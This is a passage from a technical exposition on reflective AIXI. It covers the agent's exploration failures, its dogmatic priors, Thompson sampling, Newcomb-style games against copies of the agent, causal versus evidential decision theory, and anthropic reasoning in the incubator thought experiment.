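However, the theorem does not cover actions that the agent never tries. Suppose an agent with γₜ = 2⁻ᵗ chooses between two levers at every step. The right lever always gives a reward of 0.4. The left lever always gives 0.9 in one environment, which has weight 0.2, and always gives 0.1 in the other, which has weight 0.8.

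One pull of the left lever would reveal which environment is true. The expected reward of that pull is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Afterwards, the agent would use the better lever and get 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5 per step on average. With this discounting, the first reward counts as much as all later rewards combined, so trying the left lever is worth 0.38. Always pulling the right lever is worth 0.4, so the agent does that. It then gets no evidence about the left lever, so it faces the same decision with the same weights at every later step.

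If the generous environment is the true one, the agent gets 0.4 per step forever when it could get 0.9. Its estimate of the value of its own policy is exactly right, which is all the theorem requires, but its estimate of the value of always pulling the left lever stays at 0.26.

### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every other policy has it too, even one that always takes the same action.

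To see why, suppose policy B did at least as well as policy A in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies would have to differ after some history. At the first such difference, A takes some action α with higher probability than B does, say 0.6 instead of 0.5. Consider an environment that reproduces the percepts of that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes α and 0 forever otherwise. A does better than B in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if A is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

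Leike and Hutter considered only deterministic policies, but reflective AIXI may act at random when actions tie. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extended the proof to stochastic policies and to any class that contains all computable environments. The reflective class contains them, so every policy, including reflective AIXI, is Pareto optimal in it.

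### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure the intelligence of a policy by its average value across environments:

Υ(π) = Σᵥ w(ν) · V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all environments ν in the class and V(π, ν) is the value from the start. This average equals the value of π in the mixture with the same weights. AIXI maximizes that value, so it has the highest possible score by construction. So does reflective AIXI, if the measure uses the reflective class and the agent's own weights. If those weights sum to less than 1, the measure must also include the additional hypothesis through which the oracle fills in the missing weight.

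Leike and Hutter showed that the score depends heavily on the weights, so it means little. Suppose AIXI's first action is α, and the weights put 0.99 on an environment where α leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever, with the remaining 0.01 spread over the whole class. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while a policy that starts with another action scores at least 0.99.

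This environment is also in the reflective class. The argument needs a small change if a tie makes reflective AIXI choose its first action at random. The measure can then give most of its weight to an environment that rewards only the less likely of two actions. Reflective AIXI's value there is at most 1/2, so its score is at most 0.505, while the best score is still at least 0.99.

Leike and Hutter also constructed weights under which every policy gets the same score, for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose m = 1, and in some environment action α gives reward 0.9 and action β gives 0.2. Adding an environment with the two actions swapped, at the same weight, makes both actions worth 0.55 on average. For larger m, they include a copy of every environment for each of the 2ᵐ ways of swapping the actions at the m steps. The reflective class contains all these copies. With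 such a prior, every decision of reflective AIXI would be a tie, and the oracle would determine everything the agent does.

For Solomonoff induction, changing the universal machine changes the bounds on loss only by a constant. The results above rule out a similar theorem for AIXI, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

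### Dogmatic priors

A bad choice of prior weights can also make the agent itself behave badly. Leike and Hutter call a prior dogmatic if it makes the agent follow some fixed policy π because the agent expects a bad outcome if it deviates. Such a prior exists for every computable deterministic policy.

The construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture ξ. It adds an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. If the new prior puts weight 0.99 on this environment and 0.01 on ξ, the result still dominates every environment in the class, so it counts as a universal mixture.

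Now suppose π always pulls the right lever, and the agent has learned that this gives 0.3 per step. Pulling the left lever is worth 0 if the threat is real and at most 1 if it is not, so its value is at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The agent therefore pulls the right lever, even if the left one would give 1 every time. While the agent follows π, the threatening environment and ξ assign the same probabilities to everything it observes, so the weights stay at 0.99 and 0.01. The agent might deviate only if the value of following π fell to 0.01 or below.

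The same prior can make the agent fail at a task as simple as guessing bits for a reward of 1 per correct guess. If π guesses only every third bit correctly, so does the agent, which is worse than guessing at random. By on-policy convergence, the agent learns to predict which of its guesses will be wrong, but it makes them anyway. Leike and Hutter note that an agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem. Whenever π is about to guess wrong, such an agent expects almost no reward from following π, so it has almost nothing to lose by deviating.

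Dogmatic priors also exist for the reflective class, because an oracle machine can sample from ξ while checking the agent's actions against π. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two reflective agents play matching pennies, and the first player wins a round if the sides match. One dogmatic prior makes the first player repeat the sequence heads, heads, tails, and another makes the second player always choose heads. The first player therefore wins two-thirds of the rounds. Neither player ever changes its policy, although either could win every round by doing so.

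These priors also complete the case against the intelligence measure. Computable policies can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value, because a program can store the first k actions of the worst policy, and rewards after step k hardly count if k is large. With a prior that is dogmatic about such a program, AIXI scores almost as badly. Conversely, every computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some version of the measure. Both arguments use only stored actions and environments that the reflective class contains, so they also apply to reflective AIXI.

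Such priors are hard to exclude as unnatural. Leike and Hutter calculate that a dogmatic universal machine with a threshold of 0.01 needs at most 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. For a predictor of a deterministic sequence, 7 extra bits raise the limit on wrong guesses by only seven, but an agent with the dogmatic prior may take the wrong action forever. Requiring short translations to and from a reference machine doesn't solve the problem either, because someone has to choose the reference machine.

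Reflective AIXI also depends on the choice of oracle. Given a program that loops forever without output, one reflective oracle completes it as an environment that forever punishes any pull of the left lever, and another completes it as one that rewards such pulls. Two reflective AIXIs with the same prior over programs may therefore differ in how much they explore.

### Why the agent stops exploring

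Asymptotic optimality is a more demanding guarantee that does not refer to a prior. A policy has it if, in every environment of the class, the gap between the best achievable value and the policy's value tends to 0 along the history the policy produces. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI lacks this property. Leike states the theorem for every Bayes-optimal policy in any class that contains all computable environments, so it covers reflective AIXI.

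The proof doesn't need a dogmatic prior. It uses the effective horizon, which is the smallest number of steps that contains all but at most a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. With γₜ = 2⁻ᵗ and ε = 0.01, this is seven steps, because 2⁻⁷ is the first power of 1/2 below 0.01.

In an environment μ, action β always gives a reward of 1/2, while action α starts an excursion without rewards. An excursion that starts at step t lasts for the effective horizon with ε = 1/t, so starting one at step 200 is worth at most 0.005. If μ is the true environment and has weight 0.02, its weight never falls below 0.02, because μ is deterministic and predicts every percept correctly. Always taking β is therefore worth at least 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01 under the mixture.

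If the agent started excursions infinitely often, its estimate of its own value at those moments would tend to 0 by on-policy convergence. But an optimal policy for the mixture can't have an estimated value below 0.01 when a policy with value 0.01 is available. The agent therefore stops taking α after some step t₀.

A second environment could be identical except that α gives a reward of 1 at every step after t₀. Nothing differs before then, so the agent behaves as before, never discovers the difference, and gets 1/2 per step when it could get 1. If the agent breaks ties at random, t₀ may vary, but one can choose a step after which the probability that it takes α again is as small as one likes. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent eventually settles for a strategy that further exploration does not seem likely to improve.

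Bayesian agents do better in some smaller classes of environments. Hutter showed that they are asymptotically optimal in environments with finitely many, fully observable states if the agent can always return to any state and its effective horizon grows without limit. The share of the horizon taken up by each new round of exploration then shrinks to zero. Neither AIXI's class nor the reflective class is restricted in this way.

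### Thompson sampling

One way to restore asymptotic optimality is to act on one hypothesis at a time. William Thompson proposed this method in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown rewards. Leike's version for general environments repeats three steps:

1. Draw an environment at random according to the current posterior weights.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for an effective horizon, using a value of ε that shrinks towards 0 over time.
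3. Update the weights on everything observed, and return to step 1.

In the earlier example with the generous and stingy environments, the Bayes-optimal agent never pulls the left lever. Thompson sampling draws the generous environment with probability 0.2 on each draw, so it tries the left lever after five draws on average. If the generous environment is the true one, the agent gets 0.9 per step from then on.

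Leike proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that for every environment in the class, the expected gap between its value and the best achievable value tends to 0. The theorem requires a countable class in which every environment has positive weight, but it does not require any particular discounting.

Intuitively, continued sampling corrects bad draws. If the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, it receives less than predicted and the environment loses weight. An environment that predicts too little reward may keep its weight while the agent follows the policy that is optimal for it, but it loses weight when the agent draws a better environment and receives more reward than the first one predicted. The true environment always keeps some weight, so better draws continue to occur.

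This argument proves the result for deterministic environments. In stochastic ones, a disappointing reward may just be bad luck, so Leike argues differently. On the histories that Thompson sampling produces, all environments that keep substantial weight eventually make nearly the same predictions. Since the agent has a real chance of drawing any of them, this must also hold for their predictions about what would happen under each other's optimal policies. Let μ be the true environment and ρ the one drawn. The optimal policy for μ is worth about as much in ρ as in μ. The optimal policy for ρ is worth at least as much in ρ as the optimal policy for μ is, and it is worth about the same in μ as in ρ. It is therefore nearly optimal in μ.

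The gap need not tend to 0 on every history. In Leike's example with γₜ = 2⁻ᵗ, the gap is at least 0.125 infinitely often because the agent has to keep checking whether a new source of reward has appeared. These checks become rarer, so the expected gap still tends to 0.

### Which priors work with a reflective oracle

The theorem applies to the reflective class under any prior from which the agent can draw environments. For a world to contain the agent, an oracle machine must also be able to run the agent. Wyeth and colleagues prove that an oracle machine can run it if the discount weights Γₜ are estimable and the prior over environments is estimable and sums to 1.

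A machine in the reflective class has no memory apart from the history, so it cannot store the environment it drew. Instead, it computes the probability that each environment was the last one drawn, given its actions since then. Suppose two environments had weights 0.2 and 0.8 at the last draw, and the agent has pulled the left lever twice since. If only the first environment's optimal policy pulls the left lever, the agent must have drawn that environment, and it continues with that policy until the next draw.

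Reflective AIXI does not need a prior that sums to 1, because it uses only the mixture ξ, which the oracle can complete. Thompson sampling needs the individual weights to draw an environment. If they sum to 3/4, the first draw fails with probability 1/4, and the procedure does not specify what the agent should do next. Completing ξ gives a dominant environment but no weights to draw from. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that the results might not sum to 1. In 2016, Leike and colleagues stated that an oracle machine can run Thompson sampling, without requiring that the prior sum to 1.

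When the condition holds, other agents can give positive weight to worlds that contain a Thompson sampler, which makes convergence to equilibrium possible in games between such agents.

### When mistakes are permanent

Thompson sampling also overcomes the dogmatic prior, but it can lose all future reward by doing so. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, and the right lever gives a reward of 0.3 under both. Under the first, which has weight 0.99, pulling the left lever leads to reward 0 forever. Under the second, which has weight 0.01, the left lever gives 1 every time. Thompson sampling acts on the second hypothesis in about one draw in 100, so it has a 63% chance of pulling the left lever within 100 draws and is certain to pull it eventually. From then on, it gets 1 per step if the second hypothesis is true and 0 forever if the first is true.

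Under this prior, the agent gives up a safe 0.3 per step for a long-run average of 0.01. It is still asymptotically optimal, because once it is in the trap every policy has value 0, so the gap between its value and the best achievable value is also 0. Leike and Hutter raise this objection to a time-averaged form of asymptotic optimality. They add that an agent has to explore excessively to achieve it, including in ways it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. They leave open what a good criterion would be.

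An agent can lose a lot of reward by exploring, even without traps. In an example adapted from Leike, there are 101 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.99. One of the other 100, chosen uniformly at random, always gives 1, and the rest give 0. Over 100 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first lever every time and gets 1 less in total than the best lever would have given. A Thompson sampler that redraws after every pull tries the other levers one by one and loses about 50 on average before it finds the best one.

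Regret is how much less total undiscounted reward a policy gets than the best policy for the environment. No policy can keep regret low in every environment. If one of two actions leads to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever, the right first choice is the wrong one in an environment where the effects are swapped.

Leike proved that asymptotic optimality in mean makes the average regret per step tend to 0 if the environment is recoverable and the discounting meets some conditions. An environment is recoverable if the value lost by acting badly until step t, and only then switching to the optimal policy, tends to 0 as t grows. This is a strong requirement when γₜ = 2⁻ᵗ, because the agent always looks just a few steps ahead, so the environment would have to allow ever faster recovery. The requirement is easier to meet if the effective horizon grows slowly over time. The theorem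 applies to each environment separately, so it also holds for recoverable environments in the reflective class.

The table compares the guarantees for the two agents.

| Guarantee | AIXI | Reflective AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of its own policy's value converge | Yes, in computable environments | Yes, in the reflective class, including worlds that contain such agents |
| Pareto optimality | Yes, like every policy | Yes, like every policy |
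| Highest Legg–Hutter score | Only with its own prior | Only with its own prior |
| Good behavior whatever the universal prior | No | No, and the oracle matters too |
| Asymptotic optimality | No | No |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean if Thompson sampling replaces its policy | Yes | Yes, and an oracle machine can run it if the prior is estimable and sums to 1 |

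## What reflective AIXI does when its environment runs a copy of it

Reflective AIXI's hypotheses include worlds that run reflective AIXI's own code. In such a world, the outcome depends on the agent's policy as well as its current action, because the copy follows the same policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give a practical example in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). If a self-driving car tries a careful style on randomly chosen days, other drivers can't tell which style it is using, so they treat it the same every day and careful driving looks good. Once they know that every car of that type drives carefully, they cut in front of these cars more often, and careful driving loses some of its benefit.

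### How a world can run the agent

Suppose an environment program ν reads the history h and the agent's action a, then runs the agent's code on h to get a copy's action. If there are two available actions, the code only makes the tie-breaking query about the machine T, and takes α if the oracle O answers 1 and β if it answers 0. The copy therefore always halts, so ν can compute the percept from a and the copy's action. *Reflective Oracles* gives this as the reason a world program can safely call such agents.

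T evaluates ν by querying O instead of running ν, so no chain of simulations begins. Let q be the probability that O answers 1 to the agent's query, which is also the probability that the copy plays α. The remaining circularity is in q, because T's output probability depends on q, and q must be a probability that O is permitted to use when answering a query about T.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes similar environments for practical learning agents. Such an environment can create an untrained copy of the agent, train it on any history and then check how it acts. For example, an environment can test how the agent would act if its history were the same except that every reward had been 0. The reflective class also contains such environments, because ν can put any history into the query. In the games below, the copy sees the same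 history as the agent.

The agent's own action is a separate input. Write r(a, b) for the reward when the agent plays a and the copy plays b. If only the current reward counts, the value of action a is

V(a) = q · r(a, α) + (1 − q) · r(a, β).

The agent uses the same q whichever action it considers, because q is fixed within the hypothesis, like the bias of a coin. When it considers α, it does not set q to 1, even though the copy runs the same code on the same history. *Reflective Oracles* describes such agents as using causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by the consequences it causes. The agent and the copy also call the oracle separately, with fresh randomness each time, so they can act differently whenever q is strictly between 0 and 1.

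These definitions determine what the agent can do in three simple games where it knows how the environment works and only the current reward counts. T outputs 1 with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2, so q must be 1 if α is worth more and 0 if β is worth more. If they are tied, O may use any q.

### A reward for differing from the copy

In the first game, the agent gets reward 1 if its action differs from the copy's and 0 otherwise. Then V(α) = 1 − q and V(β) = q, so T outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

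T therefore behaves like the liar machine, and the only consistent value is again q = 1/2. The game is the agent's version of the contrary world, which outputs whichever bit the predictor assigns a lower probability.

The agent's expected reward is 1/2. No policy shared by the agent and the copy could do better, because if both play α with probability p, their actions differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2.

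Decision theorists call this problem Death in Damascus. Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting in that city. Bell and colleagues also study an asymmetric version, in which going to Aleppo earns half the maximum reward even if Death is there. If q is the probability of going to Aleppo and the maximum reward is 1, the expected reward is 1 − q/2 for Aleppo and q for Damascus. These are equal at q = 2/3, which is the only consistent value and again the best shared policy.

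An exact copy must have the same q as the agent because it makes the same query. A version of reflective AIXI with different source code makes a different query, and O may answer the two queries differently. If two agents with different source code each get a reward of 1 for choosing different actions, O can make one always play α and the other always play β, so both get the full reward.

### A reward for matching the copy

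In the second game, the agent gets 0.5 if it and the copy both play α, 1 if they both play β, and 0 if they differ. Now V(α) = 0.5q and V(β) = 1 − q, so T outputs 1 with probability 0.75q.

| q | Probability that T outputs 1 | q that this requires | Consistent? | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | No | |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | Any | Yes | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 0.675 | 1 | No | |
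| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | Yes | 0.5 |

Suppose q = 1. The agent knows that the copy will play α, so α is worth 0.5 and β is worth 0. It plays α, and so does the copy. Both would be better off at q = 0, but the agent treats q as given, so it never compares q = 1 with q = 0. The outcome is even worse at q = 2/3, because the agent and the copy choose different actions 4/9 of the time.

The agent can get 1, 1/2 or 1/3 with the same code, prior and world, because each value occurs with some reflective oracle. *Reflective Oracles* proves that however one fixes an oracle's answers to some queries, there are answers to all the others that meet the reflective conditions. If the fixed answers also meet the conditions, the whole oracle is reflective. If a computer approximates the oracle with the search that Leike and colleagues describe, the result may depend on the order in which the search tries its tables.

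In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) proposes choosing among reflective oracles by how well the agents do. In one example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma each cooperate with exactly the probability that the other does. Every shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, and the oracle should select mutual cooperation. An oracle is Pareto optimal if no other consistent oracle is better for one machine without being worse for another. This criterion excludes no oracle if it counts the goals of all machines, because for every machine with some goal there is another with the opposite goal. Garrabrant therefore counts only the goals of the machines on which a computation depends. A third party that wants the two players to defect has no influence if neither of them queries the oracle about it.

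In the matching game, a cooperative oracle would select q = 0, and the agent would get 1. The oracle would change nothing in the first game, because the source code and the reflective conditions allow only one value of q. The proposal also needs a definition of when one computation depends on another. Garrabrant defines this by which machines a program queries, but calls the definition "clunky". *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) suggests using a cooperative oracle for a related agent that plays against copies of itself, but Wyeth had not yet studied the idea.

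### Newcomb's problem

The third game is a version of Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The agent can take only an opaque box (α, "one-boxing") or both the opaque box and a clear box (β, "two-boxing"). The clear box always holds 0.1. A predictor runs a copy of the agent to predict its choice. The opaque box holds 0.9 if the predictor predicts α and is empty if it predicts β.

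The opaque box is full with probability q, so

V(one-box) = 0.9q and V(two-box) = 0.9q + 0.1.

Two-boxing is worth 0.1 more than one-boxing, whatever q is. T outputs 1 with probability 0.45, so O always answers 0 and q = 0. The copy two-boxes, so the opaque box is empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets 0.1. If the agent and the copy shared a policy that always one-boxed, the agent would get 0.9.

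The same numbers describe a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, in which each player either gives the other 0.9 or keeps 0.1. Reflective AIXI and its copy both keep the 0.1. A cooperative oracle can't change this outcome, because q = 0 is the only consistent value.

### When there are more rounds to come

If the game continues forever and later rewards matter enough, reflective AIXI may one-box even though it knows how the predictor works. The copy sees the history, so the agent's action in one round can affect the copy's action in the next.

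Suppose γₜ = 2⁻ᵗ, so that the current reward counts as much as all later rewards combined. Suppose also that O makes the copy one-box until the agent first two-boxes, and two-box forever after. If the agent keeps one-boxing, it gets 0.9 in every round. If it two-boxes now, it gets 1 in this round and 0.1 in each later round, for a discounted average of 0.55. T therefore outputs 1 with probability 0.675, so O must answer 1, as assumed. After any two-boxing, the opaque box stays empty whatever the agent does, so O's answers are consistent there too.

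But O could also make the copy two-box after every history. Two-boxing is then worth 0.1, while one-boxing once is worth only 0.05, so this is also consistent. The agent's reward per round is 0.9 with one oracle and 0.1 with the other.

The pattern that sustains one-boxing works only if later rewards carry at least 1/9 of the total weight and the game has no known last round. In a known last round, the agent would two-box whatever had happened before, so it would have no reason to one-box in the round before, and so on back to the first.

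### When the agent is unsure how the box works

So far, the agent has known that the contents of the opaque box depend on a copy of the agent. Suppose it also considers the hypothesis that the contents depend directly on its own action.

| Agent's action | Copy's action | Reward if the box depends on the copy | Reward if the box depends on the agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 0.9 | 0.9 |
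| One-box | Two-box | 0 | 0.9 |
| Two-box | One-box | 1 | 0.1 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Let w be the weight of the direct hypothesis and 1 − w the weight of the copy hypothesis. If only the current reward counts, then

V(one-box) − V(two-box) = 0.8w − 0.1(1 − w) = 0.9w − 0.1.

The unknown q cancels out. The agent one-boxes if w is above 1/9 and two-boxes if it is below. If w is 0.2, for example, the agent and its copy both one-box, and the agent gets 0.9 even if the copy hypothesis is true.

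Suppose the game repeats, with a discount such as γₜ = 1000⁻ᵗ, so that the current reward carries 99.9% of the weight and the threshold stays very close to 1/9. As long as the agent's choices are deterministic, its action always matches the copy's, so only the first and last rows of the table occur. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards in those rows, so w never changes. An agent that starts with w = 0.2 gets 0.9 in every round and one that starts with w = 0.05 gets 0.1, although both predict their own rewards perfectly.

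Random choices would distinguish between the hypotheses. If w is exactly 1/9, the two actions have equal value when only the current reward counts, and O may use q = 1/2. Under the copy hypothesis, the agent and the copy then match half the time. A mismatch gives a reward of 0 for one-boxing or 1 for two-boxing, either of which rules out the direct hypothesis, so the agent two-boxes from then on. A match doubles the odds of the direct hypothesis from 1:8 to 1:4, which raises w to 1/5, so the agent one-boxes from then on.

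With weights of 2^(−K), where K is the length of a hypothesis's description in bits, odds of 1:8 correspond to 3 bits. If these were the only two hypotheses, the agent would one-box unless the description of the direct hypothesis was at least 3 bits longer than that of the copy hypothesis. The copy hypothesis will probably have the longer description, because it has to specify the agent's code. An agent that has seen no other evidence about the predictor may therefore one-box, but one that has seen the predictor's source code may not.

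Accurate information can therefore make reflective AIXI worse off. If w is 0.2 and the agent then learns that the box depends on a copy, its reward falls from 0.9 to 0.1. An agent in an ordinary environment can't expect to lose reward merely by learning something, since it could still act as it would have without the information. Here the copy receives the information too, and its response empties the box.

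Bell and colleagues draw a similar distinction between predictors. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability of each of the agent's actions, but not which action the agent will draw. They note that if a predictor foresees the actual action with a fixed accuracy, the agent faces an ordinary decision problem. With 90% accuracy, one-boxing would be worth 0.81 and two-boxing 0.19 in the game above, so reflective AIXI would one-box.

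The two hypotheses also correspond to two ways of asking what would happen if the agent acted differently. In *Reflective Oracles*, a world program calls the agent's code, and a second program describes what each possible action would cause. The second program must agree with the first when given the action the agent actually takes. In Newcomb's problem, the world program calls the agent's code twice, once to fill the box and once to choose. Replacing only the second call with a chosen action gives the copy hypothesis, and replacing both gives the direct hypothesis. If the agent's choice is deterministic, both versions of the second program meet the requirement.

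### Causal and evidential choice

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) study agents that are part of their environment. In their model, a hidden state s may influence both the agent's action and what it observes. An evidential agent considering action a uses P(s | a), the probability of s given that it takes a. A causal agent uses P(s), because its action does not cause s.

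In Newcomb's problem, the clear box contains $1,000, and the hidden state is whether the opaque box contains $1,000,000. Suppose the opaque box is full with probability 1/2 and the predictor is right 99% of the time. The evidential agent values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, so it one-boxes. The causal agent values them at $500,000 and $501,000, so it two-boxes.

Reflective AIXI treats the copy's action the way the causal agent treats the hidden state, but the causal agent's model supplies the probability of 1/2, whereas q must be consistent with what reflective AIXI does. The causal agent therefore expects $501,000 but will most likely get only $1,000. Reflective AIXI knows the opaque box is empty and takes both boxes anyway. Agents that treat their own actions as evidence may choose differently, but they need a mixture that also predicts actions.

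Everitt and colleagues also let the agent sign a contract before it chooses. Signing costs $300,000, and an agent that has signed must pay $2,000 if it two-boxes. The causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its prediction. After signing, one-boxing pays $1,000 more than two-boxing, so the predictor expects the agent to one-box, and the agent ends up with $700,000 instead of $1,000. With rescaled rewards, reflective AIXI would do the same if the environment ran the copy on a history that included the signature. If the history left out the signature, signing could not affect the opaque box, and the agent would not sign.

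The consistency condition that a reflective oracle imposes on q in the one-step games also appears in the theory of learning agents, where Bell and colleagues call it strong ratifiability. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it may take has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing meets this condition. For a coordination game with the same payoff ratios as the matching game above, Bell and colleagues find the same three solutions.

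They study agents that learn a value for each action from the rewards it has brought. If such an agent's value estimates become accurate, its policy converges, and it eventually takes only the actions it values most, then the policy it converges to must be strongly ratifiable. An agent that keeps trying both actions can't settle on one-boxing. While it one-boxes almost always, the predictor expects this and almost always fills the opaque box, so when the agent tries two-boxing, it usually receives both prizes and learns that two-boxing pays more. As its policy shifts towards two-boxing, the predictor fills the opaque box less often.

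An agent that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it takes have equal value. Every deterministic policy, including one-boxing, meets this condition. Similarly, reflective AIXI with w above 1/9 never two-boxes while the copy one-boxes, so it never observes the reward of 1 that would lead it to two-box.

A learning agent may never reach a consistent policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. Bell and colleagues point out that a learner that always takes the action it currently values most, apart from occasional exploration, can't converge to this policy. They also construct a three-action problem in which even a learner with smoother randomization moves away from the only ratifiable policy. Reflective AIXI avoids this problem because the oracle supplies a consistent q from the start.

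Reflective AIXI's choice also depends on where its reward comes from. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximizes a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected utility of the agent's action. The agent's behavior then depends on both its own decision theory and the overseer's. If an overseer used evidential decision theory to score reflective AIXI's actions, without looking in the box, one-boxing would earn a higher score than two-boxing. The agent would then one-box even though its own reasoning was causal, because the score would depend directly on its action.

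### Whether two-boxing is a defect

Everitt and colleagues argue that a decision theory should be judged by "whether you win", meaning whether it gets the most utility. By this standard, two-boxing is a mistake, because agents that one-box end up richer. Reflective AIXI's own choices give this view some support, because before the predictor runs the copy, the agent would pay for a contract that made it one-box later instead of two-boxing.

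Its reasoning also seems odd given what it knows. It concludes that one-boxing is worse by comparing the 0.1 it gets from two-boxing with the 0 it would get from one-boxing while the copy two-boxes. But the second outcome can't occur, because a deterministic agent and its exact copy always act the same way. The reflective construction was meant to let the agent model worlds that contain it, and the agent does so correctly, but its decision still depends on this impossible outcome.

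The main defense of reflective AIXI is that no policy does better in the same environment, which contains reflective AIXI's source code. If a different agent took reflective AIXI's place and one-boxed, the predictor would still run reflective AIXI's code and leave the opaque box empty, so the new agent would get 0. The one-boxer that gets 0.9 is in a different environment, where the predictor runs the one-boxer's code. In this sense, reflective AIXI's policy is optimal, as the theorem about optimal policies implies.

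Bell and colleagues and *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* define the problem differently. Their environments take the agent's policy as an input, so changing the policy also changes the prediction, and one-boxing is optimal. Both definitions are coherent. Two-boxing is better for someone who must choose an action while the copy's code stays fixed. The definition with policy-dependent environments is the relevant one for someone who is choosing which agent to build and expects others to run copies of it, and by that standard reflective AIXI is a poor choice.

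Philosophers have not settled the matter. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 31.4% favored two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. Bell and colleagues also note an ongoing debate about whether a rational decision must be ratifiable.

Replacing causal with evidential reasoning would create other problems. Everitt and colleagues discuss an example in which a parasite causes unpleasant symptoms and also makes people more likely to pet cats. Petting a cat is enjoyable, but it is evidence of being infected, so an evidential agent refuses to do it, even though refusing does not affect whether it is infected. A causal agent pets the cat, and so would reflective AIXI, because its actions do not change the weights of its hypotheses.

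An agent that one-boxes and also pets the kitten would have to distinguish a copy of its own reasoning from something that only correlates with its behavior. *Embedded Agency* (2019) mentions treating exact copies as entirely under the agent's "logical control". An agent that did this would compare 0.9 with 0.1 in Newcomb's problem and one-box. In the matching game, it would compare 0.5 with 1 and play β, whichever oracle it used. In the first game, both actions would be worth 0, so it would have to choose a probability instead of an action.

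This rule covers only exact copies, so it doesn't determine how much control the agent has over a program with different source code that usually makes the same choice, or over a copy that has seen a slightly different history. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2015 that no one had fully formalized the theories meant to handle such logical connections. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) still holds that neither causal nor evidential decision theory accurately captures the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

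## How reflective AIXI judges which copy it is

In the games above, reflective AIXI knew which player was the agent and which was the copy. But a world may contain several copies that have received the same percepts so far. The agent then needs to assign a probability to being each copy, because their next percepts may differ.

### The cost of an address

To predict what an agent will see, a program that simulates a whole world must also specify where in that world to read the agent's percepts. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, therefore defines a complete theory as a pair of programs and adds their lengths. One program generates the universe, and the other extracts an observer's data from it.

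Hutter estimates how long such an address would be. Roughly 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun. Picking out Earth among eight planets takes 3 bits, and one person among 7 billion takes 33. Each bit halves the prior weight, so these 111 bits multiply it by 2⁻¹¹¹. Hutter still considers this a small penalty given the predictive power of modern cosmology.

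Locating the data in a program's output can take many more bits. A very short program prints the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in one long string. Every finite string occurs somewhere in its output, including a complete record of our universe. But the address of that record is about as long as the record itself, so the program is useless for prediction.

### The incubator

Philosophers have proposed two competing principles for such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, you treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses with many observers.

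*Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares them using a machine called the incubator, which tosses a fair coin. On tails, it creates one room containing a man with a black beard. On heads, it also creates a second room containing a man with a white beard. The men know how the machine works, but the rooms are dark at first, so they can't see their beards.

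Suppose reflective AIXI is in one of the rooms. The world program takes n bits and the result of the toss takes one more. If there are two rooms, specifying which one the agent is in takes another bit.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Weight in the dark | Weight after seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | n + 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Heads, black beard | n + 2 | 25% | 33% |
| Heads, white beard | n + 2 | 25% | 0 |

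These are the self-sampling answers. With the self-indication assumption added, tails would have probability 1/3 in the dark and 1/2 after the agent sees a black beard. It would be incoherent to start at 1/2 and stay there after seeing a black beard, which must lower the probability of heads because a white beard would prove heads.

The same holds for larger numbers. If heads creates a trillion copies, each copy's address takes about 40 bits, and together the copies still have about half of the weight. The self-indication assumption would make heads a trillion times as likely as tails. *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* defends that conclusion against Solomonoff induction, which makes a world with so many more copies at most a few times as likely.

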